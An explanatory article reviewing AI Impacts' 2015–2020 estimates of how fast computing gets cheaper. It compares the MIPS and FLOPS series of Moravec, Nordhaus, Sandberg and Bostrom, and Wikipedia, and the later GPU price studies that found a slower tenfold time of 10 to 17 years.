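# AI Impacts' estimates of how fast computing gets cheaper

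## What is being measured, and the data that existed before 2015

AI Impacts is a research group in Berkeley, California, that gathers evidence on how and when artificial intelligence may develop. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014. Between 2015 and 2020 it published a series of pages on how fast computing power gets cheaper. The first, *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), compared older studies and estimated that the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew tenfold about every four to five years. Later pages on graphics chips found a slower recent pace, with a tenfold gain every 10 to 17 years.

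The group wanted the number because forecasters often predicted when advanced AI would arrive by estimating when enough computing would become affordable. An essay on the website of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies, gives a simple example. Its author estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second and that the best PC of the day was five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) slower. Assuming that computing at a given price improved by 2.5 orders of magnitude a decade, a PC would match the brain in two decades, in the late 2020s.

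The result of this calculation depends on the tenfold time, which is the number of years computing takes to become ten times cheaper. An improvement of 2.5 orders of magnitude a decade gives a tenfold time of four years, and over 20 years it multiplies the computing a dollar buys by 100,000. With a tenfold time of 12 years, the multiple over the same 20 years is about 46, and the essay's gap takes 60 years to close.

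AI Impacts later repeated the calculation more carefully. It estimated the brain's computing power at 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) and the price of human labour at very roughly $100 an hour. At that wage, hardware that runs day and night for three years could cost $2.6 million and still match a human on price, which sets the threshold at 4 to 130 billion FLOPS per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 delivered 0.3 to 30 billion FLOPS per dollar. The ranges overlap, so hardware might already have reached the threshold. At the unfavourable end of both ranges, it fell short by a factor of about 430, which would take 11 years to make up at the faster rate and 32 at the slower. Storage was a smaller concern, since AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* put the price of enough storage to hold a brain's contents at $300 to $3,000 in 2015.

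Whether affordable hardware would lead to human-level AI is a separate question. Grace (2015) described two possibilities in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*. The brain may use easy algorithms, in which case AI would arrive soon after the hardware, or having enough hardware may be basically irrelevant.

### Units and conversions

Price-performance is computing speed per dollar, and speed can be measured in several ways. FLOPS counts arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a fractional part, which scientific programs do in bulk; a billion FLOPS is a gigaFLOPS, or GFLOPS. MIPS, millions of instructions per second, is an older measure that suits general-purpose processors. Its weakness is that instructions vary widely, from moving a number to dividing one. In *The Progress of Computing* (2002), the Yale economist William Nordhaus compared MIPS to rating an engine by its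 revolutions per minute and pointed out that it ignores both the size of the numbers and the mix of operations. From the mid-1980s, MIPS ratings often came from running a short program called Dhrystone rather than from counting instructions. Testers compared the result with that of the VAX 11-780, a Digital Equipment machine that by convention scored exactly 1 MIPS.

Studies report progress either as growth in performance per dollar or as a fall in price, and the two need different conversions. If performance per dollar grows by a fraction g each year, it has multiplied by (1 + g)^t after t years. Setting that equal to ten gives

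tenfold time = ln 10 / ln(1 + g).

If the price of a unit of speed falls by a fraction d each year, then (1 − d)^t has to reach one tenth, and

tenfold time = ln 10 / −ln(1 − d).

Growth of 55 percent a year produces a tenfold increase in 2.303 / 0.438, or about 5.3 years. A price that falls 13 percent a year takes 2.303 / 0.139, or about 16.5 years, to fall to a tenth of its starting level.

It is easy to use the wrong formula. Putting the 13 percent fall into the growth formula gives 18.8 years. The error is much larger at high rates. Nordhaus (2001), in an earlier draft of *The Progress of Computing*, gave the fall in computing costs after 1990 as 58 percent a year, and wrote that at the latest rate computing power was growing a hundredfold each decade. That matches 58 percent annual growth, whereas a 58 percent annual fall in costs would mean an increase of nearly 6,000-fold. By 2002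 he had added a footnote warning that 80 percent growth is only a 44 percent decline.

### Moravec's formula and Nordhaus's series

Most of the long series go back to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who published a list of machines in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and later extended it. Moravec needed one scale for machines with very different designs, and took it from information theory: a computer's power is the number of bits of information it delivers per second as it moves from one internal state to the next. As Nordhaus presents it, the formula is

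power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length] / [(7 × add time + multiply time) / 8].

The numerator approximates the number of bits involved in one operation. Word length is the size of the numbers the machine handles, the logarithm of memory is the number of bits needed to identify one memory location, and the 6 is a fixed allowance. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The formula is useful because these few facts are on record for nearly every computer since 1940 and for some earlier calculators.

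Nordhaus multiplied the result by 0.05 to bring it into line with modern benchmarks. His unit of computer power is, in his words, the ability to add twenty 32-bit numbers in a second, and a million units should equal 1 MIPS. His example is a machine that does 20 million additions a second, multiplies five times more slowly, and has 32-bit words and 640 bits of memory. The numerator for this machine is 6 + 9.3 + 32, or 47.3 bits. An addition takes 50 nanoseconds and a multiplication 250, so the weighted average is 75. Dividing 47.3 bits by 75 nanoseconds and multiplying by 0.05 gives about 31.5 million units, but Nordhaus gives one million.

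The error is probably in the example and the verbal definition, not in the formula, although dividing the bits by 32, the standard word, would also make the example work. Nordhaus's clerk with pencil and paper takes 10 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and two minutes to multiply them. With a 32-bit word and nothing for memory, the formula as printed gives exactly 0.08 units, the figure he reports for hand calculation. The VAX is further evidence, because Nordhaus's 2001 draft put it at 0.5 to 2 million additions a second, so a machine rated at 1 MIPS cannot need 20 million. If he scaled every machine alike, the growth rates are unaffected, because a constant factor cancels out.

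That proviso matters because the series combines several measures. For the earliest devices, Nordhaus used addition times, which he converted with Moravec's formula. For machines from about the Second World War to 1975, he used an index that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation devised in 1966, which also accounts for input and output time and bases its mix of operations on real scientific and commercial programs. For later machines he used benchmarks, first Dhrystone and then the suites of the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation. Combining these measures assumes that each agrees with the next where they meet. Nordhaus acknowledged large margins of error for many machines, and a preliminary comparison suggested to him that everyday software had sped up significantly less between 1992 and 2002 than the scientific tests implied.

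The collection grew from 107 devices in the 2001 draft to 187 in 2002 and 253 in the published article, Nordhaus (2007), *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. The article sets the speed of hand calculation at one. In 2001 Nordhaus could trace at least partial performance data for only 10 of the 18 earliest systems, and his inquiries to the compilers of the original lists produced nothing useful. In 2002 he described Moravec's data as poorly documented and in places inaccurate, and began verifying all of it from original sources.

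Nordhaus charted the cost of using a machine, whereas the other series use the price of buying it. He adjusted for inflation, using 1998 dollars in the first draft and 1996 dollars in the second. His annual cost for each machine included 10 percent interest, 30 percent depreciation (20 percent in the later draft) and running costs, spread over 2,000 hours of use. This probably explains why his figures sit about seven orders of magnitude away from Moravec's, a gap that made AI Impacts think his vertical axis was mislabelled. Two thousand hours is 7.2 million seconds, so 40 percent interest and depreciation comes to one 18-millionth of the purchase price per second, a difference of a little over seven orders of magnitude.

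### The other series, and who borrowed from whom

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, drew the best-known chart of this kind, which plots calculations per second per $1,000 across the twentieth century. The version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is titled *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*. Its source list includes *Mind Children* and Moravec's online list of processors, along with museum sites, chronologies and magazine articles, but does not show which source was used for each machine.

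Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studied technical progress in general, sorted information technology by function (storing, transporting and transforming information) in a 2006 paper and followed a measure of capability for each. Magee (2007) explained in a set of slides that the approach tracks what a technology can do, not how widely it spreads. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) started from Koh and Magee's figures for MIPS per dollar, added newer processors from hardware websites and adjusted for inflation. They considered a later chart of Kurzweil's but did not use it, because they could not find his data sources and did not know whether he had corrected for inflation.

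John McCallum compiled a separate list of processor prices and speeds. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used it in their *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2008) to plot MIPS and FLOPS per dollar, in 2007 dollars. Their FLOPS figures came from LINPACK, a benchmark that solves systems of linear equations. They also found that FLOPS rises roughly as MIPS to the power 0.89, so a tenfold gain in MIPS goes with about a 7.8-fold gain in FLOPS.

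| Series | Measure | Where the machine data came from |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 draft | Cost of use per MIPS equivalent | Moravec, with Kurzweil as a further source; army surveys; his own figures for recent machines |
| Nordhaus, 2002 draft | Cost of use per million units of computer power | Moravec's list, rechecked; army surveys; Knight; McCallum for recent machines |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Moravec and about a dozen other sources |
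| Koh and Magee, 2006 | MIPS per dollar | Largely Moravec |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014 | MIPS per dollar | Koh and Magee; hardware websites |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | MIPS and FLOPS per dollar | McCallum |

The 2015 page compares four efforts: Nordhaus, Sandberg and Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Rieber, and a price list from Wikipedia. It does not include Kurzweil's chart, though some of his data may have come in through Nordhaus's first draft. AI Impacts recognised that two of the four rest on Moravec and suspected that the others drew on similar sources. Nordhaus's agreement with Muehlhauser and Rieber on the early decades therefore mostly reflects their shared use of Moravec's data. McCallum's list is a better check because it does not appear to draw directly on Moravec, but it can only check the 2001 version of Nordhaus, because the 2002 version took its data on recent machines from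 McCallum.

### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Some critics doubted that there was a steady trend. Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, examined the popular claims that chips, processing power or computing per dollar doubled every 18 months, and found that the evidence supported none of them. The MIPS ratings of Intel's processors took somewhat more than three years to double in the decade after 1971, then did not rise for about three and a half years from 1982. Tuomi also argued that an analyst who can choose the date of each point can easily produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart. For example, a 16-kilobit memory chip could be dated to 1976 by first availability, or perhaps to 1983 by volume shipped.

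Tuomi cited studies from before the early 1990s that found quality-adjusted price falls of 20 to 30 percent a year, and converted these into halving times of 45 and 32 months. The correct halving times are 37 and 23 months, which are closer to the popular figure of 18 months but still slower. Tuomi's figures are the doubling times for growth of 20 and 30 percent a year. The studies are also open to challenge, because most inferred a computer's quality from its components. Nordhaus held that this method misses much of the gain in performance. From 1970 to 2002 the official American price index for computers fell 12 percent a year, while his own measure fell 35 percent a year.

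Muehlhauser and Rieber report that Kurzweil answered Tuomi's criticisms by comparing a quarter-MIPS computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars, with a 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for $2,000. He wrote that if Tuomi were right, neither machine had ever existed. If "several million" means three million and the reply dates from about 2003, computing per dollar grew roughly six-million-fold, or tenfold every 5.3 years. But two machines give only an average rate, and Tuomi had not denied that computing had become vastly cheaper. Muehlhauser and Rieber concluded that Tuomi used "exponential" strictly, to mean a constant rate, while Kurzweil used it very loosely. Under the strict meaning, Nordhaus's data favour Tuomi, since Nordhaus's regressions show statistically significant changes of pace in 1940, 1960 and 1980.

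## The 2015 synthesis: ten times cheaper every four to five years

In March 2015 AI Impacts reported that the computing a dollar could buy had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century, whether measured in MIPS or in FLOPS. Since the 1940s, MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years and FLOPS per dollar every 7.7 years. The page, last updated in June 2022, now also gives the slower recent rate from graphics chips.

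AI Impacts compared published growth rates. It took a rate from each of four sources, or read one off a chart or table, and expressed it as the time needed for a tenfold improvement. It left combining the datasets for further work. Only Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, gave separate rates for MIPS and FLOPS.

| Source | Unit | Period | Tenfold time (years) |
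|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | MSOPS | 1940–2001 | 5.3 |
| | | 1960s and 1970s | more than 8.8 |
| | | 1980–2001 | 3.9 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | whole series | 5.6 (5.3–5.9) |
| | | latest 20-year fits | 3.5 |
| | FLOPS | whole series | 7.7 (6.5–9.2) |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 1940–2014 | 5.2 |
| | | 2000–2014 | 4.0 |
| Wikipedia | GFLOPS | 1961–2015 | 3.9 |
| | | 1997–2015 | 3.2 |

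The Nordhaus rows are converted from annual growth rates of 55 percent, under 30 percent and about 80 percent. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted their own curves. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent bootstrap intervals, which come from refitting a curve to many random resamples of the data. For the other two sources, AI Impacts divided the number of years between two dates by the orders of magnitude gained in that time. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series gained 14.2 orders of magnitude in 74 years, including 3.5 in the last 14 years. Wikipedia's gained 14 in 54 years, including 5.7 in the last 18 years.

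### The figures for MIPS

For the five-year figure, AI Impacts accepted Nordhaus's view that an MSOPS is roughly a MIPS, which gave it three estimates: about 5 years from Nordhaus, about 5 from Muehlhauser and Rieber, and 5.6 from Sandberg and Bostrom. The small gap between the last two may be due only to their different end dates. If Muehlhauser and Rieber's series gained 3.5 orders of magnitude after 2000, it gained 10.7 in the 60 years before, or one every 5.6 years. Sandberg and Bostrom had no data after 2002, so they missed most of the faster gains after 2000.

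Other fits give similar results. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted Nordhaus's data and found that costs fell tenfold every 5.6 years, while Kurzweil's 1999 data gave them 6.7 years. In his 2002 draft, Nordhaus lowered his average rate of improvement since 1940 to close to 50 percent a year, which implies a tenfold time of 5.7 years. In his 2007 article, he reported that the cost of a computation fell 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 percent a year after that. These rates are yearly changes in the natural logarithm of price, so dividing 2.303 by the rate gives the tenfold time, which is 6.2 years before 1980, 3.6 years after, and about 4.7 years for the whole period.

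A series that chains several benchmarks together could still drift over 60 years, so Nordhaus checked his against simple arithmetic. His colleague Ray Fair ran 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. By Moravec's formula, those times made the machine 470 billion times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper. The chained index gave 410 billion, and a 15 percent difference is negligible over eleven orders of magnitude.

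The four-year figure needs checking, starting with the 80 percent annual growth AI Impacts gives for Nordhaus. If the 58 percent a year in his 2001 draft were ordinary growth, computing would take five years to become ten times cheaper, not four. But Nordhaus calculated his decade rates by regressing the logarithm of price on time, so they are probably logarithmic, and a logarithmic 58 percent equals ordinary growth of 79 percent. The draft's stated average of 55 percent a year supports this reading. Its six decade rates since 1940 combine to 52 percent if they are logarithmic, but to 41 percent if they are ordinary growth rates and 78 percent if they are ordinary price falls. AI Impacts' 80 percent therefore looks right, and Nordhaus's remark about a hundredfold gain per decade looks too low, since the logarithmic rate gives about 330-fold.

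AI Impacts wrote that all four estimates for recent decades give 3.5 to 4 years for computing to get ten times cheaper. The Wikipedia estimate falls in that range only over the full 54 years, since AI Impacts' own calculation from 1997 onwards gives 3.2 years. None of the recent estimates covers exactly 1990 to 2015. Nordhaus's covers 1980 to 2001, and Muehlhauser and Rieber's starts in 2000.

After 2002 the figure relies on data from Wikipedia and from Muehlhauser and Rieber, and AI Impacts was unsure whether the two agreed. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data appeared to cover only ordinary processors and to decline sharply in the last few years, while Wikipedia's prices kept falling fairly evenly as its list moved to GPUs. Muehlhauser and Rieber thought their data showed a continuing exponential trend, but warned that "dark silicon", the part of a chip that must stay switched off to prevent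 overheating, might slow it.

The recent rate also depends on the benchmark. For 1992 to 2002, Nordhaus compared his index with WorldBench, a set of tests by the magazine *PC World*. Performance per dollar grew at a logarithmic rate of 62 percent a year on his index, or tenfold every 3.7 years, and 52 percent a year on WorldBench, or tenfold every 4.4 years.

### FLOPS and the Wikipedia list

AI Impacts had two long-run estimates of how long FLOPS take to become ten times cheaper, 7.7 years from Sandberg and Bostrom and 3.9 years from Wikipedia. It chose 7.7 because Wikipedia had only two entries from before 1990, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom had hundreds.

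That was a sensible choice between the two, but the 7.7 figure is less well supported than the MIPS figure. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that fewer machines had FLOPS measurements, and their FLOPS graph is noisier. Their analysis of how FLOPS and MIPS moved together starts in 1970, so "since the 1940s" is probably too early a start date for the FLOPS series.

Their conversion between the units does not quite reproduce the number either. If FLOPS rises as MIPS to the power 0.89, a tenfold time of 5.6 years for MIPS implies 6.3 years for FLOPS, just below the bottom of their interval. The more cautious exponent of 0.8, which they recommended for projections, gives 7.0 years. Some of the remaining gap may be due to which machines had LINPACK scores. Over five-year periods between 1970 and 2000, the more reliable exponents were all close to 1, which supports AI Impacts' decision to give one recent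 figure for both units.

The Wikipedia list has a different problem, because its editors changed how they selected machines. For the years when no single machine could reach one GFLOPS, they added up the price of enough copies of "a fast computing platform" to reach it. For later years, they listed the cheapest platform that could reach it alone. A fast platform is not necessarily a cheap one, so the early prices may be too high compared with the later ones, which would make the price decline look too steep. AI Impacts called the table dubious and spent about half an hour trying to substantiate the 2015 price, without success.

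The long-run rate also depends heavily on the table's first row, for 1961. Fourteen orders of magnitude above the 2015 price of $0.08 is $8 trillion, so the 1961 price must have been near that when AI Impacts copied the table. In a post on a Toronto Metropolitan University blog, Salustri cites Wikipedia's table for a 1961 price of $8.3 trillion in 2013 dollars. The post gives the current price as $0.16, which matches the table's entry for November 2013, so the $8.3 trillion figure was probably in the table before 2015.

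By November 2017, Wikipedia had replaced the old 1961 price. The copy in AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* lists $145.5 billion, also in 2013 dollars. That is the inflation-adjusted cost of about 2,400 IBM 7030 Stretch supercomputers, originally priced at $7.78 million each. A Stretch performed one multiplication every 2.4 microseconds, so 2,400 of them would perform a billion a second. The new price is one fifty-seventh of the old one. With the 2015 price unchanged, the price falls by 12.3 orders of magnitude between 1961 and 2015 instead of 14, and the average time for it to fall tenfold is 4.4 years instead of 3.9.

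The estimated rate depends just as much on the table's last row. The lowest price in AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* is about $3 per GFLOPS, nearly 40 times Wikipedia's. If $3 is the final price, prices fell tenfold every 5.1 years from the revised 1961 price, and every 4.3 years from the 1997 price, instead of every 3.2 years with Wikipedia's final price.

The revision also narrows the disagreement with Sandberg and Bostrom. The revised table has only two entries before 1990, for 1961 and 1984, and between them prices fall tenfold every 6.5 years. With the old first row, the figure would have been 4.4 years. Two machines cannot establish a trend, but the table is now consistent with a slower fall in the price of FLOPS in the early decades.

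### How many of the estimates are independent

The three estimates behind the MIPS figure provide only two lines of evidence, because two of them share data. Nordhaus's estimate and Muehlhauser and Rieber's both draw on Moravec's list, and Sandberg and Bostrom's draws on McCallum's. The FLOPS figure rests on McCallum's list and a handful of rows on Wikipedia.

Even these lines may share older material. GSI's *cpu performance* appears to be a German physics laboratory's copy of McCallum's table. It cites Knight's 1966 study for early machines such as the IBM 7090, and Nordhaus also used that study from 2002 on. Nordhaus's 2007 article doesn't add a third line, because it relies on McCallum, as the 2002 draft did.

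The agreement between 5 and 5.6 years suggests that neither list contains a gross error. The compilers selected machines differently, with Koh and Magee keeping only those that set a new record, so such an error in one list would probably have made the results disagree. The comparison cannot test whether MIPS is a good measure of useful computing, because both lists use it. It also cannot separate the price of computing from the price of a computer. Nordhaus gives the example of a $218 processor inside an $809 Dell. He calculated that if computing made up all of a machine's value in 1965 and a quarter of it in 2005, leaving out the rest would raise the annual price fall from 45 to 48 percent. That would shorten the time for a tenfold price fall from 5.1 years to 4.8, a smaller change than the choice of benchmark makes.

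### Whether one rate fits the whole record

Progress before electronic computers was slow by any of these measures. AI Impacts called it "ambiguous and small". From Muehlhauser and Rieber's chart, it read an improvement of 2.4 orders of magnitude in 48 years, or tenfold every 20 years, and it noted that Nordhaus had measured negative growth. In his 2007 article, Nordhaus estimated that prices fell 0.6 percent a year before 1945, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, so the trend is statistically indistinguishable from zero. His medians show somewhat more progress, with the cost of a given amount of computing falling to a fifth between hand calculation and the typical machine of 1900 to 1939. He considered all his pre-1945 estimates subject to large errors.

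A formal test of the constant rate already existed when AI Impacts wrote. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, took Koh and Magee's six series, which track each of their three functions both in absolute terms and per dollar. Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each, which assumes a constant growth rate and errors that are independent of one another. Nagy and colleagues found that neither assumption held. They let errors at nearby dates be correlated, and replaced the line with a curve:

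log y(t) = log[1 + λ(α + βt)] / λ.

Here y is performance at date t, α and β set the level and slope, and λ bends the curve. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes α + βt, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If λ is negative, growth accelerates, and the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year (0.693 times the size of λ) until it reaches zero and performance becomes infinite.

λ was statistically significantly negative in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant exponential rate. The dates they estimated for infinite performance were too uncertain to mean much, and they did not expect it to happen because it is physically impossible. They also tried two exponentials joined at a break, and Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. The two-piece curve scored best in five of the six series after a penalty for its extra parameters,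 but the differences were too small to settle which curve was right. They warned that a curve that fits past data well may not predict the future.

Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, so the slow years before 1940 may account for much of the rejection of a constant rate. A constant rate since 1940 could pass this test, but it fits the other data poorly. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted 20-year stretches of their MIPS series, the tenfold times clustered around 4.4, then 8.7, then 3.5 years. In Nordhaus's published regression, the tenfold time is 10.7 years for the decade from 1975 and 3.1 years for the next decade.

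Progress slowed before it sped up, so it did not accelerate steadily either. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that cheap home computers with weak processors had pulled down the average in the 1970s and 1980s. Nordhaus's 2001 draft put the slowest growth in the 1960s, and in 2007 he left open when and why progress slowed.

The five-year figure is therefore an average over faster and slower periods and over different kinds of machine. When Sandberg and Bostrom compared computers of similar price, they found that a tenfold improvement took 4.3 to 7.1 years, with the cheapest computers improving fastest.

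How much this matters depends on what the estimate is used for. Grace (2015) argued that a rough conversion between MIPS and FLOPS was precise enough for estimating when hardware would match the brain, because a factor of ten corresponds to only about four years. At the pace of the 1970s and 1980s, it would correspond to nearly nine. Sandberg and Bostrom's narrow interval around 5.6 years reflects their uncertainty about the past average, and for projections they used a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years. Over 20 years, the ends of the narrow interval differ by a factor of 2.4 in computing per dollar, and the ends of the wide range differ by a factor of about 2,600.

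## The slower trend found in graphics chips, 2017 to 2020

In November 2017 AI Impacts checked whether computing was still getting ten times cheaper every four years. It studied GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many simple calculations in parallel. By then they were the cheapest source of FLOPS. The price of computing on them was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. A larger study in 2020 found that a tenfold fall took about 17 years for standard arithmetic.

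### Why a short period needs better data

Price errors distort a long trend less than a short one. If price-performance rises by 15 orders of magnitude in 75 years, it grows tenfold every five years on average, and a tenfold error in the final price changes that only to 4.7 or 5.4 years. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, suggested that the usual long-run charts would look fine even if each point were accurate only to within three orders of magnitude. Over five years, however, price-performance gains 1.25 orders of magnitude if it grows tenfold every four years and 0.42 if it does so every twelve, so a tenfold price error is larger than the difference between those gains.

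Accurate figures were hard to find. Published speeds came from different benchmarks, or from none that the publisher named, and the results of two benchmarks changed substantially over time, apparently after updates. Many machines had no launch price on record. AI Impacts wrote in *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) that it had often found mistakes by looking for the cause of unbelievable results. It warned that this method leaves behind the errors that make results look believable. If the group expected the four-year trend to continue, this bias would have made it less likely to find the slowdown it reported.

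### The two estimates of November 2017

For one estimate, AI Impacts took launch prices and theoretical peak speeds from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD GPUs and of Intel's Xeon Phi, a similar kind of chip. A theoretical peak speed is calculated from a chip's specifications, and programs rarely reach it. AI Impacts assumed that the shortfall stays roughly constant over time, in which case it does not affect the trend. It estimated from a chart that the best price-performance had improved by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten.

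These speeds are for single precision, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in 32 bits. In double precision, which uses 64 bits, price-performance had not improved for five years and had become markedly worse. AI Impacts disregarded that series because GPU makers seemed to be sacrificing double precision, which graphics rarely needs. Some of the chips ran up to 32 times slower in double precision than in single.

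The other estimate used Passmark, a website that collects benchmark results and prices. AI Impacts retrieved archived copies of Passmark's ranking of the 50 GPUs with the best performance per dollar and tracked the 95th percentile, roughly the third-best card. The very best scores were unreliable because they appeared and then vanished, whereas a real bargain in 2012 should still have been on sale in 2013. Performance per dollar at the 95th percentile doubled every 3.7 years, which is a tenfold gain every 12 years.

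The two series use different measures of speed and different prices. Passmark's prices are from the day each page was archived, so they include discounted old cards. The agreement between the series is good evidence about GPUs but weaker evidence of a slowdown, because neither series slowed between 2011 and 2017. The slowdown appears only when these GPU figures are compared with the four-year figure, which came from other benchmarks and mostly from other kinds of machine. AI Impacts acknowledged that the change of measure might explain the difference. Grace thought it probably did not, but was puzzled that the new prices were often far lower than the old trends predicted, and wondered whether progress had briefly sped up in between.

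### The unexplained gap between the 2015 and 2017 prices

AI Impacts also had trouble establishing price levels. In April 2015 it found six combinations of a processor and a GPU that cost between $3.22 and $4.17 per GFLOPS, using speeds measured with LINPACK or with DGEMM, a matrix-multiplication test. It therefore doubted Wikipedia's price of $0.08. When it updated *Current FLOPS prices* (2015) in 2017, the cheapest GPUs cost $0.03 per GFLOPS at peak speed, not counting the processor. Peak speeds can be ten times actual speeds, so it estimated a real price of $0.03 to $0.30.

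AI Impacts did not believe that prices had fallen 10- to 100-fold in two years. It attributed the apparent drop to error and noise, and kept $3 as an upper limit in case the new estimate was wrong. In January 2018 AI Impacts republished the 2015 survey with a note that, according to newer records, prices had been below $1 since 2008. The note added that AI Impacts had not resolved the conflict.

Precision probably explains much of the gap. DGEMM uses double precision, and LINPACK normally does too, whereas the $0.03 figure is for single precision. Consumer cards are much slower in double precision. Nvidia launched the GeForce GTX 970 in September 2014 at $329, with a peak of 3,494 GFLOPS in single precision and 109 in double. That works out to $0.09 per GFLOPS in single precision and $3.02 in double.

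AI Impacts wrote that its cheapest single- and double-precision prices were similar, but the low end of the range in its summary table is $0.03 for single precision and $0.30 to $0.80 for double. The $3 price from 2015 is 4 to 10 times the double-precision prices. This difference could come mainly from the gap between peak and measured speed, and partly from the cost of the processor. Wikipedia's 2015 price also seems right as a peak figure, since a $903 computer with 11,500 GFLOPS costs $0.078 per GFLOPS.

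The 2017 update contains a separate arithmetic error. AI Impacts spread purchase prices of $0.03 to $3 per GFLOPS over three years of continuous use and reported an hourly price of $1.1 × 10^-7 to $1.1 × 10^-5. Three years is 26,280 hours, so the correct range is ten times higher, $1.1 × 10^-6 to $1.1 × 10^-4. The 2015 survey had the correct hourly figure for $3. The update also gives an hourly cost of $3.4 × 10^-6 for GPUs, which corresponds to $0.09 per GFLOPS and fits the purchase prices. The error does not affect the trend, but a forecaster who started from the lower hourly prices would expect any given price 10 to 16 years too early, since that is how long AI Impacts had just estimated a tenfold fall would take.

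### The 2020 study

Asya Bergal was the primary author of AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS*, published in March 2020. She compared release prices, which makers recommended at launch, with active prices, which shops charged at a later date. Active prices are closer to what buyers paid and reflect discounts on older cards.

The 38,138 active prices came from Passmark and covered 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020. Bergal adjusted them for inflation and matched them with peak speeds from the hardware database TechPowerUp. Some cards were briefly very cheap, apparently because a seller had one or two to clear. To exclude these prices, she removed the cheapest 5 percent in each period and took the lowest that remained. The periods were 10 days long for single precision and 30 days for half precision (16-bit numbers), where data was scarcer. She then fitted an exponential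 trend to these minimums.

The study also covered fused multiply-add, an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Neural networks perform huge numbers of these operations, and Nvidia had begun to build units called Tensor Cores just for them.

| Type of arithmetic | Release prices | Active prices (95% interval) | Active prices, to end of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 12.5 | 17 (16.3–18.1) | 16 |
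| Half precision | 8 | 10 (8.8–11) | 8 |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 (4–5.2) | not given |

Each figure is the number of years it takes for the price of computing to fall tenfold. For single precision, the release price data start in November 2007 and the active price data in March 2011. For half precision, they start in September 2014 and January 2015, respectively. AI Impacts preferred the active prices and gave headline figures of 17, 10 and 5 years, rounding the last one up.

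For single precision, the tenfold time is 12.5 years by release prices and 17 years by active prices. Starting the release prices in 2011 raises the first figure to 13.5 years, and AI Impacts did not explain the rest of the gap. Different starting prices may account for it. In early 2011 the lowest release price was about $0.135 per GFLOPS, and the lowest active price was about $0.10 because a popular card, the Radeon HD 5850, had dropped from $259 to $185. (AI Impacts gives these prices in dollars per FLOPS, but $0.0001 per FLOPS would be $100,000 per GFLOPS, so the unit must be a million FLOPS.) By 2020 the lowest release price was still $0.03, the same as in 2017, and a $20 bounty for finding a cheaper GPU had gone unclaimed for two months. A fall from $0.135 to $0.03 between March 2011 and January 2020 gives a tenfold time of 13.5 years. If active prices also ended near $0.03, a fall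 from $0.10 over the same period gives 17 years.

This sensitivity makes the interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years look too narrow. The bootstrap resamples a single set of prices, so it leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which price and which source to use. A second set of prices, from the data-sharing site Kaggle, gave a tenfold time of 12 years on its own and 16 when Bergal combined it with Passmark's. She reasonably distrusted the Kaggle prices, since they included cheap sales in 2014 of a card that came out in 2016. But Passmark's prices seem to come only from Amazon, Newegg and eBay, with no record of how many cards were available, and companies that buy in bulk may pay different prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* used a larger dataset partly to reduce the sensitivity to such choices.

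The shape of the trend is also uncertain. A straight line fitted the single-precision prices about as well as an exponential did, which is unsurprising given that prices fell by only half an order of magnitude. AI Impacts chose the exponential because earlier computing prices had followed one.

### Cryptocurrency and the faster half-precision rates

GPU prices rose in 2017, when cryptocurrency miners were buying large numbers of cards. To see whether the miners had caused the slow trend, AI Impacts refitted it using only data up to the end of 2016. The estimated time for the price of single-precision computing to fall tenfold was 16 years instead of 17, so the miners had not caused the slow trend.

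The same check for half precision covers only two years and contains an inconsistency. AI Impacts reports that prices fell by about 14 percent a year in 2015 and 2016, "which would yield a factor of ten over ~8 years". At that rate a tenfold fall would take about 15 years, and doing it in eight would require a fall of about 25 percent a year. The percentage is more likely the error, because the summary table also gives eight years. If 14 percent were right, half-precision prices would have fallen more slowly before the mining boom than over the whole period, and the conclusion that the two trends were similar would not hold for them.

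Half precision improved faster than single precision under either reading of the full period, and AI Impacts suggested that this might be a "catching up" effect. Transistors that do one kind of arithmetic take up chip space that could be used for another. Chipmakers had only recently begun to give space to half precision, and its price-performance can rise quickly while they give it more, even if the underlying technology is not improving any faster.

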